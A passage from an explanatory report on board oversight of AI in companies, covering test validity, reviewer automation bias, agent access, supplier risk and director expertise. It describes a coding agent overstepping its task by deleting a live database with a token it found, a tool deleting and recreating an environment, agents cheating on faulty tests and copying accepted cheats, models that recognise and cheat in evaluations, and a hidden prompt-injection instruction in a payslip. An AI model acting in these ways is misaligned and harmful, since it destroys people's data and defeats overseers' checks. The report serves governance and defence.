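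The bank may notice drift late, because a loan can take two years to go bad. In the meantime it can watch for early signs, such as an unexplained fall in approvals in one district. Loan losses provide no information about applicants who were wrongly refused, so some lenders approve a small random sample of people who narrowly miss the cut-off to see whether they repay, and accept the resulting losses.

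A supplier can also change the model itself, sometimes without changing the product's name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, although the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Both GPT-4 versions are now obsolete, but a newer model may still be better on average and worse at the one task a company uses it for. A test of the old version cannot show whether this has happened. Changing the instructions the company gives the model, or the documents it searches, can have the same effect.

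A director should ask what has changed since the last test. An adequate answer includes the date of the test, the exact version tested, and how the company would learn of an update. It also covers a fixed set of cases that staff rerun after every change, and what result would make them return to the previous version or turn the system off.

### Why a good test may not predict behavior in use

Test cases are often easier or tidier than real ones. For example, the medical-records company Epic makes software that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the software ranked the patient with sepsis as riskier 63%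 of the time, while Epic had reported 76 to 83%. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the software before they use it, but that is also a reason not to rely on the supplier's figures.

Developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text, which may include published test questions and their answers, so a high score can reflect memory instead of skill. To measure this, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new questions to match a popular public test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new questions, though the leading models' scores barely dropped. A company can avoid this problem by keeping its own test questions private.

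Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that some recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Models sometimes cheat in evaluations as well, and AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. These problems matter for advanced language models, particularly those that act as agents, but not for a simple loan-scoring model, which only turns numbers into a score.

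The best evidence usually comes from real work. Before launch, the bank could run the loan model for three months alongside its loan officers, who would decide without seeing the scores, and then look into every disagreement. This takes time, but it tests the model on real cases that the supplier did not choose.

A director should ask how the test differed from everyday use. There is always some difference, so "there was no difference" is a bad answer. An adequate answer explains where the test cases came from and whether the developer could have seen them before, then compares the test result with results from live use.

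### What human reviewers miss

When directors worry about errors, management often replies that a person checks every result. Workday similarly argues in court that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject.

People who review AI recommendations tend to follow them. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. They were online volunteers with no job to fill, so recruiters might be less easily swayed.

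Experts also follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists examine 50 breast scans, along with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists got 82% of scans right when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced got 80% and 20% right, respectively.

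Deloitte gave two accounts of its reviewers. In the September 2025 letter, it said it had trained staff to check AI output against the sources, and they had reviewed the output but missed some errors. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive wrote that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. If reviewers skipped the check, managers need to enforce it, but if they did it and still missed the errors, the company needs a better check.

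Rare errors make a human reviewer's job harder. If a model is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and her manager may praise her for working quickly. A heavy workload also makes errors harder to catch. A loan officer who reviews 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough to read the model's answer but hardly enough to open the applicant's file.

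Human review can still help, especially if reviewers reach their own view before they see the model's answer. Its value also depends on which errors they catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and reviewers catch 80% of errors in a trial. The same catch rate would let 20 of the 100 through, but it applies only if the errors in the trial were as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers are most likely to miss the errors that look most plausible.

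A director should ask what share of errors the reviewers catch, and how management knows. An adequate answer is based on planting realistic errors in the reviewers' normal work without warning them. It also includes how much time reviewers have for each case and how often they overrule the model. If they almost never overrule it, either the model is excellent or they aren't really checking, and the share of planted errors they catch will show which.

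## AI agents, access rights and suppliers

If the bank lets an agent release loans, a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. Directors then need to know what the system can do when it makes a mistake, as well as how often it makes them.

### How an agent works

An agent consists of a goal, a language model, tools, credentials and a loop. The goal is an instruction in ordinary words, such as "complete this loan application". The tools are programs the agent can operate, such as a bank's document store, email and payment system. The credentials are passwords or digital keys, often called tokens, that give the agent access to those programs. The loop is ordinary software that runs the model repeatedly.

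The software gives the model the goal and a list of tools. The model generates a request, perhaps to open the applicant's payslip. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Next the model might request a credit report, then draft an email about a missing bank statement. This continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps. Because nobody writes out the steps in advance, agents are useful for work that doesn't follow a fixed procedure, but nobody can list everything an agent might do.

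A model by itself can only produce text. It can move money only if someone connects it to a payment system and gives it credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce.

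A director who sees only error rates can misjudge which AI agent is riskier. Suppose one agent drafts replies to customers and gets 5% of them wrong, while another makes payments of up to $50,000 and gets 0.1% wrong. Over 10,000 tasks, the first produces 500 bad drafts, which staff can fix in a few minutes each. The second makes ten wrong payments, which could cost up to $500,000 in total.

An agent's access also tends to grow. The agencies describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and reviews that access only at launch. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

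### Twenty steps at 99%

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable, but a task may take 20 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the task, the chance of success is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.818, or about 82%.

Nearly one task in five fails. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.95% of steps right, which means about one mistake in every 2,000 steps.

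| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Errors are often not independent. Suppose one application in 100 contains a scan so poor that the agent gets all 20 steps wrong, and it handles the other 99 perfectly. Each step is still 99% reliable on average, but now 99% of tasks succeed. At the other extreme, if no task ever contains more than one error, only 80% succeed. So when errors cluster, fewer tasks fail, but each failed task contains more errors.

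Agents can also recover from mistakes. A coding agent that gets an error message when it runs its program can try again, which raises the success rate above the figure the multiplication gives. But it may instead build on its mistake. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse.

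Management should measure how many whole tasks the agent completes correctly instead of estimating this by multiplying the success rates of individual steps. It should also report the worst failures separately, because an average hides them.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Abdelwahab works for Railway, which hosts other companies' software. He was writing about a Railway customer, PocketOS, a small business whose software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

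The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a key did not match what the system expected. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, roughly the equivalent of a hard disk, on Railway's servers.

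The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and says he did not know it could also delete data. The agent used it to send Railway a single command, which required no confirmation and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database customers were using. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

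The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

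Railway recovered the data that weekend. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed this. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". Railway had kept disaster backups at another site. Some accounts still describe a permanent loss. Chandler (2026) reported in May, in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss". Both probably rely on Crane's first post, written before the recovery.

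The agent did its damage in seconds, and the recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler that much of the delay before then arose because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request.

### Which control would have worked?

PocketOS's one safeguard was a set of written instructions. Crane says that Cursor's rules and his own project's rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unless a user asked. When he asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane called a confession. Because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, it is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, though it does suggest that the rules were part of the text the model was working from. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) concludes that companies should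 treat written rules for AI as guidance and rely on limits built into the system.

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway did not offer one. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, but did not make it obvious which to choose. Even a token limited to one project might have let the agent delete that project's data.

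A delay before erasing data was the control most likely to have contained the damage. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could change their mind. Deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. If the delay had covered those commands too, Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it, whichever token the agent had used. Railway has since extended the delay to those commands.

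PocketOS could not have added that delay itself, but it could have kept a daily copy of its database with another company. At worst, it would then have lost a day's bookings.

### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon, which has far more engineers than PocketOS, had four serious incidents on its retail website in one week in early March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shoppers could not check out for about six hours during one of them. Amazon disputes how much AI was involved in the incidents.

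The evidence against the AI tools comes from internal documents. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that safeguards for some new uses of generative AI were "not yet fully established" and that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the note.

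Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules and said its own systems had let one engineer's error spread further than it should have.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the note covered several months and the reply about a week, and because a change can be AI-assisted even if a person wrote the code. But they directly contradict each other on the approval rule. Amazon also said the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the engineer was following an AI tool's bad advice. Amazon has said it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding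 isn't source of outages* points out that the company has released no data that would let outsiders check.

A similar argument arose over an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to calculate costs was down for 13 hours. Amazon told GeekWire that the cause was "a misconfigured role", meaning the wrong access rights, and that this could happen with any tool. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, The Stack reported.

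### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, including emails, web pages and uploaded files. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in that material. For example, a loan applicant might upload a payslip containing an instruction, in tiny white text, to treat the income as verified. A loan officer would not see the instruction, but the model would process it and might follow it. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, and they have no fully reliable way to tell the two apart.

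An attacker who can manipulate an agent doesn't need a password, because the agent already has one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They recommend filters that look for hidden instructions, but say such controls only partly reduce the risk.

A company should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do afterwards. The most dangerous agents read material from outsiders, have access to private data, and can send information out of the company, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal data.

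The bank could also split the work. One agent would read the applicant's documents and fill in a form with fixed fields, and separate software with no access to the documents would make the payment to an account the bank had already checked. A hidden instruction could still produce a false income figure, but it couldn't redirect the money. This arrangement takes longer to build and works badly for unusual applications.

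### Agents that staff bring in themselves

Employees also use AI that the company has not approved, often because it saves time and the approved tool is worse or doesn't exist. In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after staff put sensitive source code into ChatGPT. A chatbot can leak only what someone pastes into it, but an employee may connect an agent to her mailbox, her calendar and the customer database, and it can then do almost anything she can.

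If the branch manager who pastes applicants' letters into a chatbot switches to an agent that answers them for him, the bank's logs may show only that he sent the replies. Nobody will have tested the agent or limited its access, and the bank may have no contract with its supplier. The agent will also be missing from any list of AI systems that management gives the board.

Management can find some unapproved AI use by checking expense claims, network traffic and the outside apps that staff have given access to their work accounts. Banning this use may just move it to personal phones. It probably works better to provide a decent approved tool, make it quick to request another, and promise not to punish people who report what they already use. Approval takes some time, but if it takes three months, staff will use tools without it.

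### When agents copy one another

Companies also run groups of agents that pass work to one another, so one agent can invent an account number and the next can treat it as fact. Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance.

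Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code just to satisfy them. An agent could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test, or by stopping and reporting the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

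Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. In another experiment, a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. With a warning present, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the file marked it as accepted.

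Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. The gap mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new agent for each task may be a simple precaution.

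These results may not apply to a bank. Every task was a programming problem with a deliberate fault, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Still, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a group. Suppose the bank's software marks an application complete whenever every box has an entry. If one agent fills in the income box with a guess, others that see the completed file might do the same. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes checks the agents cannot see. For example, the bank could compare a random sample of income figures with the original documents before marking the batch complete.

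### Dependence on suppliers

PocketOS relied on Cursor for the agent, Anthropic for the model and Railway for hosting. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full access. Days later, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported seeing no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

Contracts usually leave most of the loss with the customer. Standard terms for cloud and AI services commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. If the bank pays $200,000 a year for an agent that wrongly releases $5 million, and can't recover the money, the cap would leave it at least $4.8 million short. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a small vendor might be unable to pay even if it accepts unlimited liability.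 Some AI developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce, but that promise doesn't cover a wrong payment.

Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and many other companies build products on them. A bank might buy a chatbot, a coding tool and a document reader from three vendors, then find that all three stop working when one developer's servers fail. A similar failure happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. To see this risk, directors need a list of the company's AI systems that names each system's underlying model as well as its vendor.

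A developer can also withdraw a model. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to software developers in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April, and ended their access in July. A company that had built a product on the model had about three months to choose another and repeat its tests, since results from an old model do not carry over to a new one. Contracts can help by fixing the version, requiring notice of changes and giving the customer time to move, though a small customer may have to accept the standard terms.

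A second supplier reduces the dependence, but the company has to test and maintain two systems. For many uses, a manual fallback is enough. The bank could check whether its loan officers still know how to process applications without the agent, and how many they could handle in a week. The EU's DORA rules require banks to have exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions.

Backups should not all depend on one supplier. In 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, though no AI agent was involved. The fund had kept backups elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

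### Controls and what they cost

Directors should recognize the main controls on an agent and know the drawbacks of each, but they do not need to design the controls themselves. If directors don't know the drawbacks, management may present a control as having none, or drop it later because it slows people down.

| Control | What it does | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the access its task requires | Slower setup; the agent stops when it needs more access |
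| Approval before irreversible actions | Makes a person confirm payments, deletions and similar steps | Minutes or hours for each action |
| Separate backups | Keep copies that the agent's credentials cannot reach | Almost none for the agent; staff time to test them |
| Logs | Record what the agent did, under its own identity | Almost none for the agent; staff time to read them |
| Spending limits | Cap each payment and the daily total | Valid payments above the limit wait |
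| A tested way to stop | Halts the agent and cancels its credentials | Work pauses during rehearsals |

Approval usually takes the most staff time. If the bank's agent handles 400 loans a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes more than 33 hours of staff time a day. Checking only the largest tenth takes less than three and a half hours. Requiring approval for everything can also be less safe, because reviewers in a hurry tend to click yes.

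Irreversible actions are not always obvious. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that tried to book gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Few companies would have required approval for changes to a waiting list, and the person harmed was a third party.

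A spending limit restricts losses even when nobody is monitoring the agent. If the bank caps the agent's payments at $500,000 a day and staff review them every morning, a fault should cost no more than about $500,000 before someone can catch it. On a busy day, the cap would make some borrowers wait until the next morning for their money.

A stop button is more useful against slow failures, such as an agent that sends wrong offers all afternoon, than against fast ones. It would not have saved PocketOS, because nobody can react to a deletion within nine seconds. Staff should test the button while the agent is working, since halting an agent halfway through a payment can itself cause problems. They also need to know who may press it at night without asking permission.

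Companies also need to test their backups. In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The backup failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. In March, an agent deleted the database of an online course site run by Alexey Grigorev, though his cloud supplier restored it within a day. According to Chandler, Grigorev then added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent.

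Logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them and has its own identity, separate from any employee's. The logs can also be too long to read, so the bank might have staff look first at refused requests, unusual payments and any change to the agent's access rights.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give stricter advice than any of these controls, telling organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. Under that advice, the bank would not let an agent release loans. That may be too strict for small payments to accounts the bank has already checked, particularly if staff make more mistakes than the agent. But the agencies' advice to expand an agent's access in stages is sound. The bank could have the agent prepare offers for three months while loan officers send them, then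 let it send offers below $5,000, and return to the earlier stage if errors rise. This would delay much of the saving by several months, so the board should agree to the timetable before management promises the saving in the budget.

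## Whether a board needs its own AI expert

A director can learn from a list to ask for a false positive rate or an AI agent's spending limit. Judging the answer is harder, and few directors have built or tested an AI system. One remedy is to appoint someone who has. The most detailed evidence on whether this helps comes from cybersecurity, where boards have had the same problem for longer.

### What directors asked their security chiefs

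*Inexpert Supervision*, a field study by Lowry, Vance and Vance in *Management Science*, draws on interviews with 20 company directors, five of whom had cybersecurity expertise. It also draws on interviews with 11 executives, most of them CISOs, and seven consultants, all of whom report to boards on cybersecurity or advise them.

The boards did much of what published guidance recommends. They received the CISO's report at least once a year, and some hired consultants and took training. But most of the experts said directors without expertise tended to ask superficial questions, such as "How are we doing?", or to react to a breach in the news by asking whether it could happen to them. Some relied on lists of questions from directors' associations without fully understanding the questions. One expert director called the briefings "a dialogue of the deaf", in which the CISO talks like an engineer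 and the lawyers and MBAs on the board nod and say thank you.

A consultant told the researchers that a director's first question hardly matters, because anyone can look one up. The consultant thought the second to fifth questions were more useful, because they depend on what the chief information security officer has just said. At the bank that bought a loan model, a director might ask whether the model is fair and be told that it passed its bias test. A director who had tested such models would then ask how many rural applicants the test included, and whether the team had adjusted the model after seeing the first results.

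Most directors without AI expertise did not think they were missing much. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with two statements. Not everyone gave a view on both.

| | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise substantially affects how directors question the CISO | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Effective oversight of cyber risk requires expertise on the board | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

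One director, who had invited the company's CISO to join the interview, did not see how an expert on the board would improve oversight. The CISO disagreed, saying that an expert would make oversight more structured and deeper.

### Security chiefs who coached the board

Nearly all the CISOs spent time teaching their boards about cybersecurity, which is reasonable in itself. Some also told directors what a good security program looks like, how advanced the company's program needed to be, and what the board should see in reports. One steered the board toward a particular kind of audit because the directors "didn't know what they were asking for". Another gave the board a list of questions to ask the CISO. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, and Sandlin and colleagues also warn against it.

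Two directors who volunteered for extra work got different results. The first, who was also a chief information officer, asked for an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied that nobody could know without a review. The company's CISO said the review would never have happened without that director, and that it forced the team to start measuring its progress. The second director, who had no expertise, met regularly with the company's technology and security chiefs. The technology chief described these meetings as three to four hours of training for the director. They may have helped the director later, but they took up executives' time without improving the security program.

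Directors who don't know the subject also find it hard to notice what a report leaves out. One CISO recalled a former boss who always wanted performance shown in the best possible light. Twelve of 16 executives and consultants, and four of the five expert directors, were concerned that CISOs filter their reports. More of the non-expert directors dismissed this concern than shared it, and one said that CISOs, like internal auditors, have no reason to hide things. In a later survey of 33 other CISOs, the median estimate was that 40% of CISOs filter reports to make themselves or their bosses look better. This is weak evidence, since only 2% of the people invited took the survey and they were guessing about others.

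### Symbolic oversight without pretense

Earlier researchers often blamed symbolic oversight, which never tests what management says, on powerful chief executives, friendships between directors and managers, or boards that wanted to look diligent to outsiders. Lowry and colleagues argue instead that the directors sincerely thought their briefings and questions worked. The directors were not giving in to power, since CISOs usually rank at least one level below the top executives. The directors had copied these practices from regulators, other boards and professional bodies, and lacked the knowledge to see when the practices achieved little.

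If this is right, the threat of lawsuits will not help much, because these directors already believe they are doing their job. They would also rarely be liable under Delaware law, since a Caremark claim requires directors to know that they are failing.

The study included only five expert directors. The researchers found participants through snowball sampling, in which interviewees suggest other people to interview, so the group may not be typical. Expert directors have an interest in saying that expertise matters, and other directors in saying that it doesn't, and the researchers accept that such bias is possible and perhaps likely. The CISOs' agreement with the expert directors is more persuasive, but a CISO may also want a director who will argue for a bigger security budget. One CISO instead said that expert directors can get too involved and take up the security team's time.

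The researchers also didn't measure outcomes, such as breaches or losses. Their interviews show that experts and non-experts experience the same meeting very differently, but not that companies with expert directors are safer. Other researchers have tried to answer that question with company data.

*The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that AI raises problems similar to those of cybersecurity oversight. They could be worse with AI, because many companies have no single executive in charge of it who could answer the board's questions or coach the board.

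### Why the counts of AI experts disagree

Published counts of AI experts on boards vary widely. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, from the business research group The Conference Board, puts the share of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise at 2.7% in 2025. EY's review of the year's shareholder meetings, *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026), found that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience had risen from 11% in 2022 to 37%. *Enhancing AI Governance*, which Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood wrote for the index company MSCI, found an AI expert on 25% of boards in mid-2025, up from 15% in December 2021. The highest figure, 68%, comes from Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026), which uses data from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS).

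| Count | Companies | What qualifies | Boards with at least one | Share of directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | AI expertise the company discloses | – | 2.7% |
| Henderson and Smith | S&P 500, 2026 | AI experience the company cites to shareholders | 37% | 5% |
| Tufford and colleagues | 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed markets, mid-2025 | Professional experience or an advanced degree in AI | 25% | 2% |
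| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | Experience in AI, machine learning or a related topic | 68% | About a fifth of non-executives |

Much of the gap between 2.7% and 37% arises because the first is a share of directors and the second is a share of boards. A typical S&P 500 board has about 11 members. If 5% of directors have AI experience, the average board has 0.55 of them, so at most 55% of boards could have one. The actual figure is 37% because some boards have several. If 2.7% of directors have AI experience, the average is about 0.3 per board, enough for at most 30% of boards. The two counts are therefore fairly close, and EY's is more recent, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

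Most of the remaining difference comes from how AI experience is defined. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Corporate boards triple AI oversight assignments as technology governance takes priority* (2025) reports that the AI experience companies cited in EY's previous review included running a company with AI projects, holding a certificate in AI ethics and sitting on an AI company's board. Morgan Stanley explains that ISS accepts experience in "a related topic", which could cover many people in business. MSCI's definition is stricter and excludes both bachelor's degrees and experience gained only as a director.

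All four counts depend on what companies choose to write about their directors, and the wording has probably changed since ChatGPT appeared. A company may now list "AI experience" for a director who ran a data-analysis team in 2015 and has learned nothing new since. In the ISS data, 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. Tufford and colleagues avoided the effect of changing wording by applying each director's latest biography to the whole period, so the rise they found, from 15% to 25%, reflects changes in who sat on the boards.

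Their method has another weakness. They had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 read each biography and vote on whether the person was an AI expert. They estimate that this was 97% accurate, based on 254 biographies that analysts also read. But only about 2% of the directors were experts, so answering "no" every time would have been about as accurate. They also found no biography for 21% of the directors and counted them all as non-experts.

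### What MSCI counts as effective

Only 14% of the boards in MSCI's sample had what Tufford and colleagues called integrated expertise, which means having at least one AI expert who meets four conditions. The expert must be independent of management and of any controlling shareholder, and must sit on fewer than four boards. The expert must also own at least $150,000 of the company's shares, or the company must have a share-ownership policy for directors. The last condition is that the expert leads the board or belongs to a committee that handles audit, pay, governance, nominations or risk.

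Experts failed the committee test most often. Boards might be recruiting experts and then ignoring them, but the test also seems to rule out experts who sit only on a technology committee, where they might be most useful. Directors who have just joined could fail simply because they are new. Investors who discussed the findings with MSCI in April 2026 pointed out that a committee member may have no real influence, and that European companies less often pay directors in shares. This difference in pay may help explain why 25% of US boards passed, compared with 14% overall.

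These tests measure a director's position and incentives, so they cannot show whether she ever challenged anyone. The report also overstates its results when it concludes that most boards with AI expertise have failed to integrate it. More than half of those boards passed every test (14% of all boards, out of the 25% with expertise). However, the investors widely agreed that boards' current AI oversight is largely symbolic. They based this view on their own meetings with companies, which are probably better evidence than the 14%.

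### The 10.9-point advantage

The most striking claim for expert directors is that companies with them are more profitable. Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, reports that companies with "digitally and AI savvy" boards had an average return on equity (profit divided by shareholders' stake) 10.9 percentage points above their industry average. Companies without such boards were 3.8 points below. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* presents the result as evidence that an AI-savvy board is "a major competitive advantage".

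Woerner and her colleagues collected the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US-listed companies with revenue above $1 billion. They used machine learning and 162 keywords, including terms for AI and technology ethics, to identify savvy directors. A board counted as savvy if it had at least three such directors, and 26% did. The researchers then compared the financial results of companies with and without savvy boards to industry averages.

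The team had done a similar study in 2019 with 275 keywords and phrases about digital technology. In that study, 24% of boards qualified, and their companies did about 30% better than others on several measures. When the team applied the same keywords in 2024, 72% of boards qualified and the link with performance had disappeared. The team then wrote a new list focused on newer technologies, and the link reappeared.

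There is a sensible reason for the change, since knowledge that was unusual in 2019 may be ordinary now. But a researcher who can revise the definition after it stops working is more likely to find a pattern by chance. A fairer test would fix the new list now and check it against results from later years. The keywords also measure how a company describes its directors. A successful company with a good communications team may be more likely to mention AI in its directors' biographies, whatever the directors know about it.

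Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that the directors caused the higher returns. Companies with savvy boards were worth an average of $15.5 billion more than their industry average, while companies without them were worth $5.4 billion less. Large, profitable companies can more easily recruit sought-after directors, so the success may have come first. The biographies and financial data also cover the same period, from early 2021 to early 2024. Finally, comparing averages cannot separate the board's effect from that of the company's size or business.

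Return on equity is also an odd measure of a board's skill with technology, because a company can raise it by borrowing, without improving the business. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year on $1 billion of equity, a return of 10%. It then borrows $500 million to buy back shares and pays $25 million a year in interest. Ignoring tax, it now earns $75 million on $500 million of equity, a return of 15%.

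The result provides no evidence about safety, because a board could be very good at finding profitable uses for AI but poor at noticing the people those uses harm. If the bank saves money by skipping tests of its loan model, its return on equity goes up, and that figure doesn't count the creditworthy applicants the bank wrongly refuses.

### For and against an expert director

The best argument for an expert director is that she can ask follow-up questions and understand the answers. She can also judge whether the executive in charge of AI is competent. Other directors may have to infer this from how confident he sounds. Her presence may also improve reports before they reach the board. One executive told Lowry and colleagues that a chief information security officer has to prepare more thoroughly when an expert will be in the room.

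Tufford and colleagues warn of "authority bias", in which the other directors defer to the board's AI expert and stop doing their own checking. If ten directors skim the report on the loan model because the eleventh has read it, the board's oversight depends on her alone. She may also be isolated. A board chair told the MIT researchers that one digitally savvy director had made little difference and that two "talked mostly to each other". Technology became part of every board discussion only when there were three, but few boards could give three seats to AI experts.

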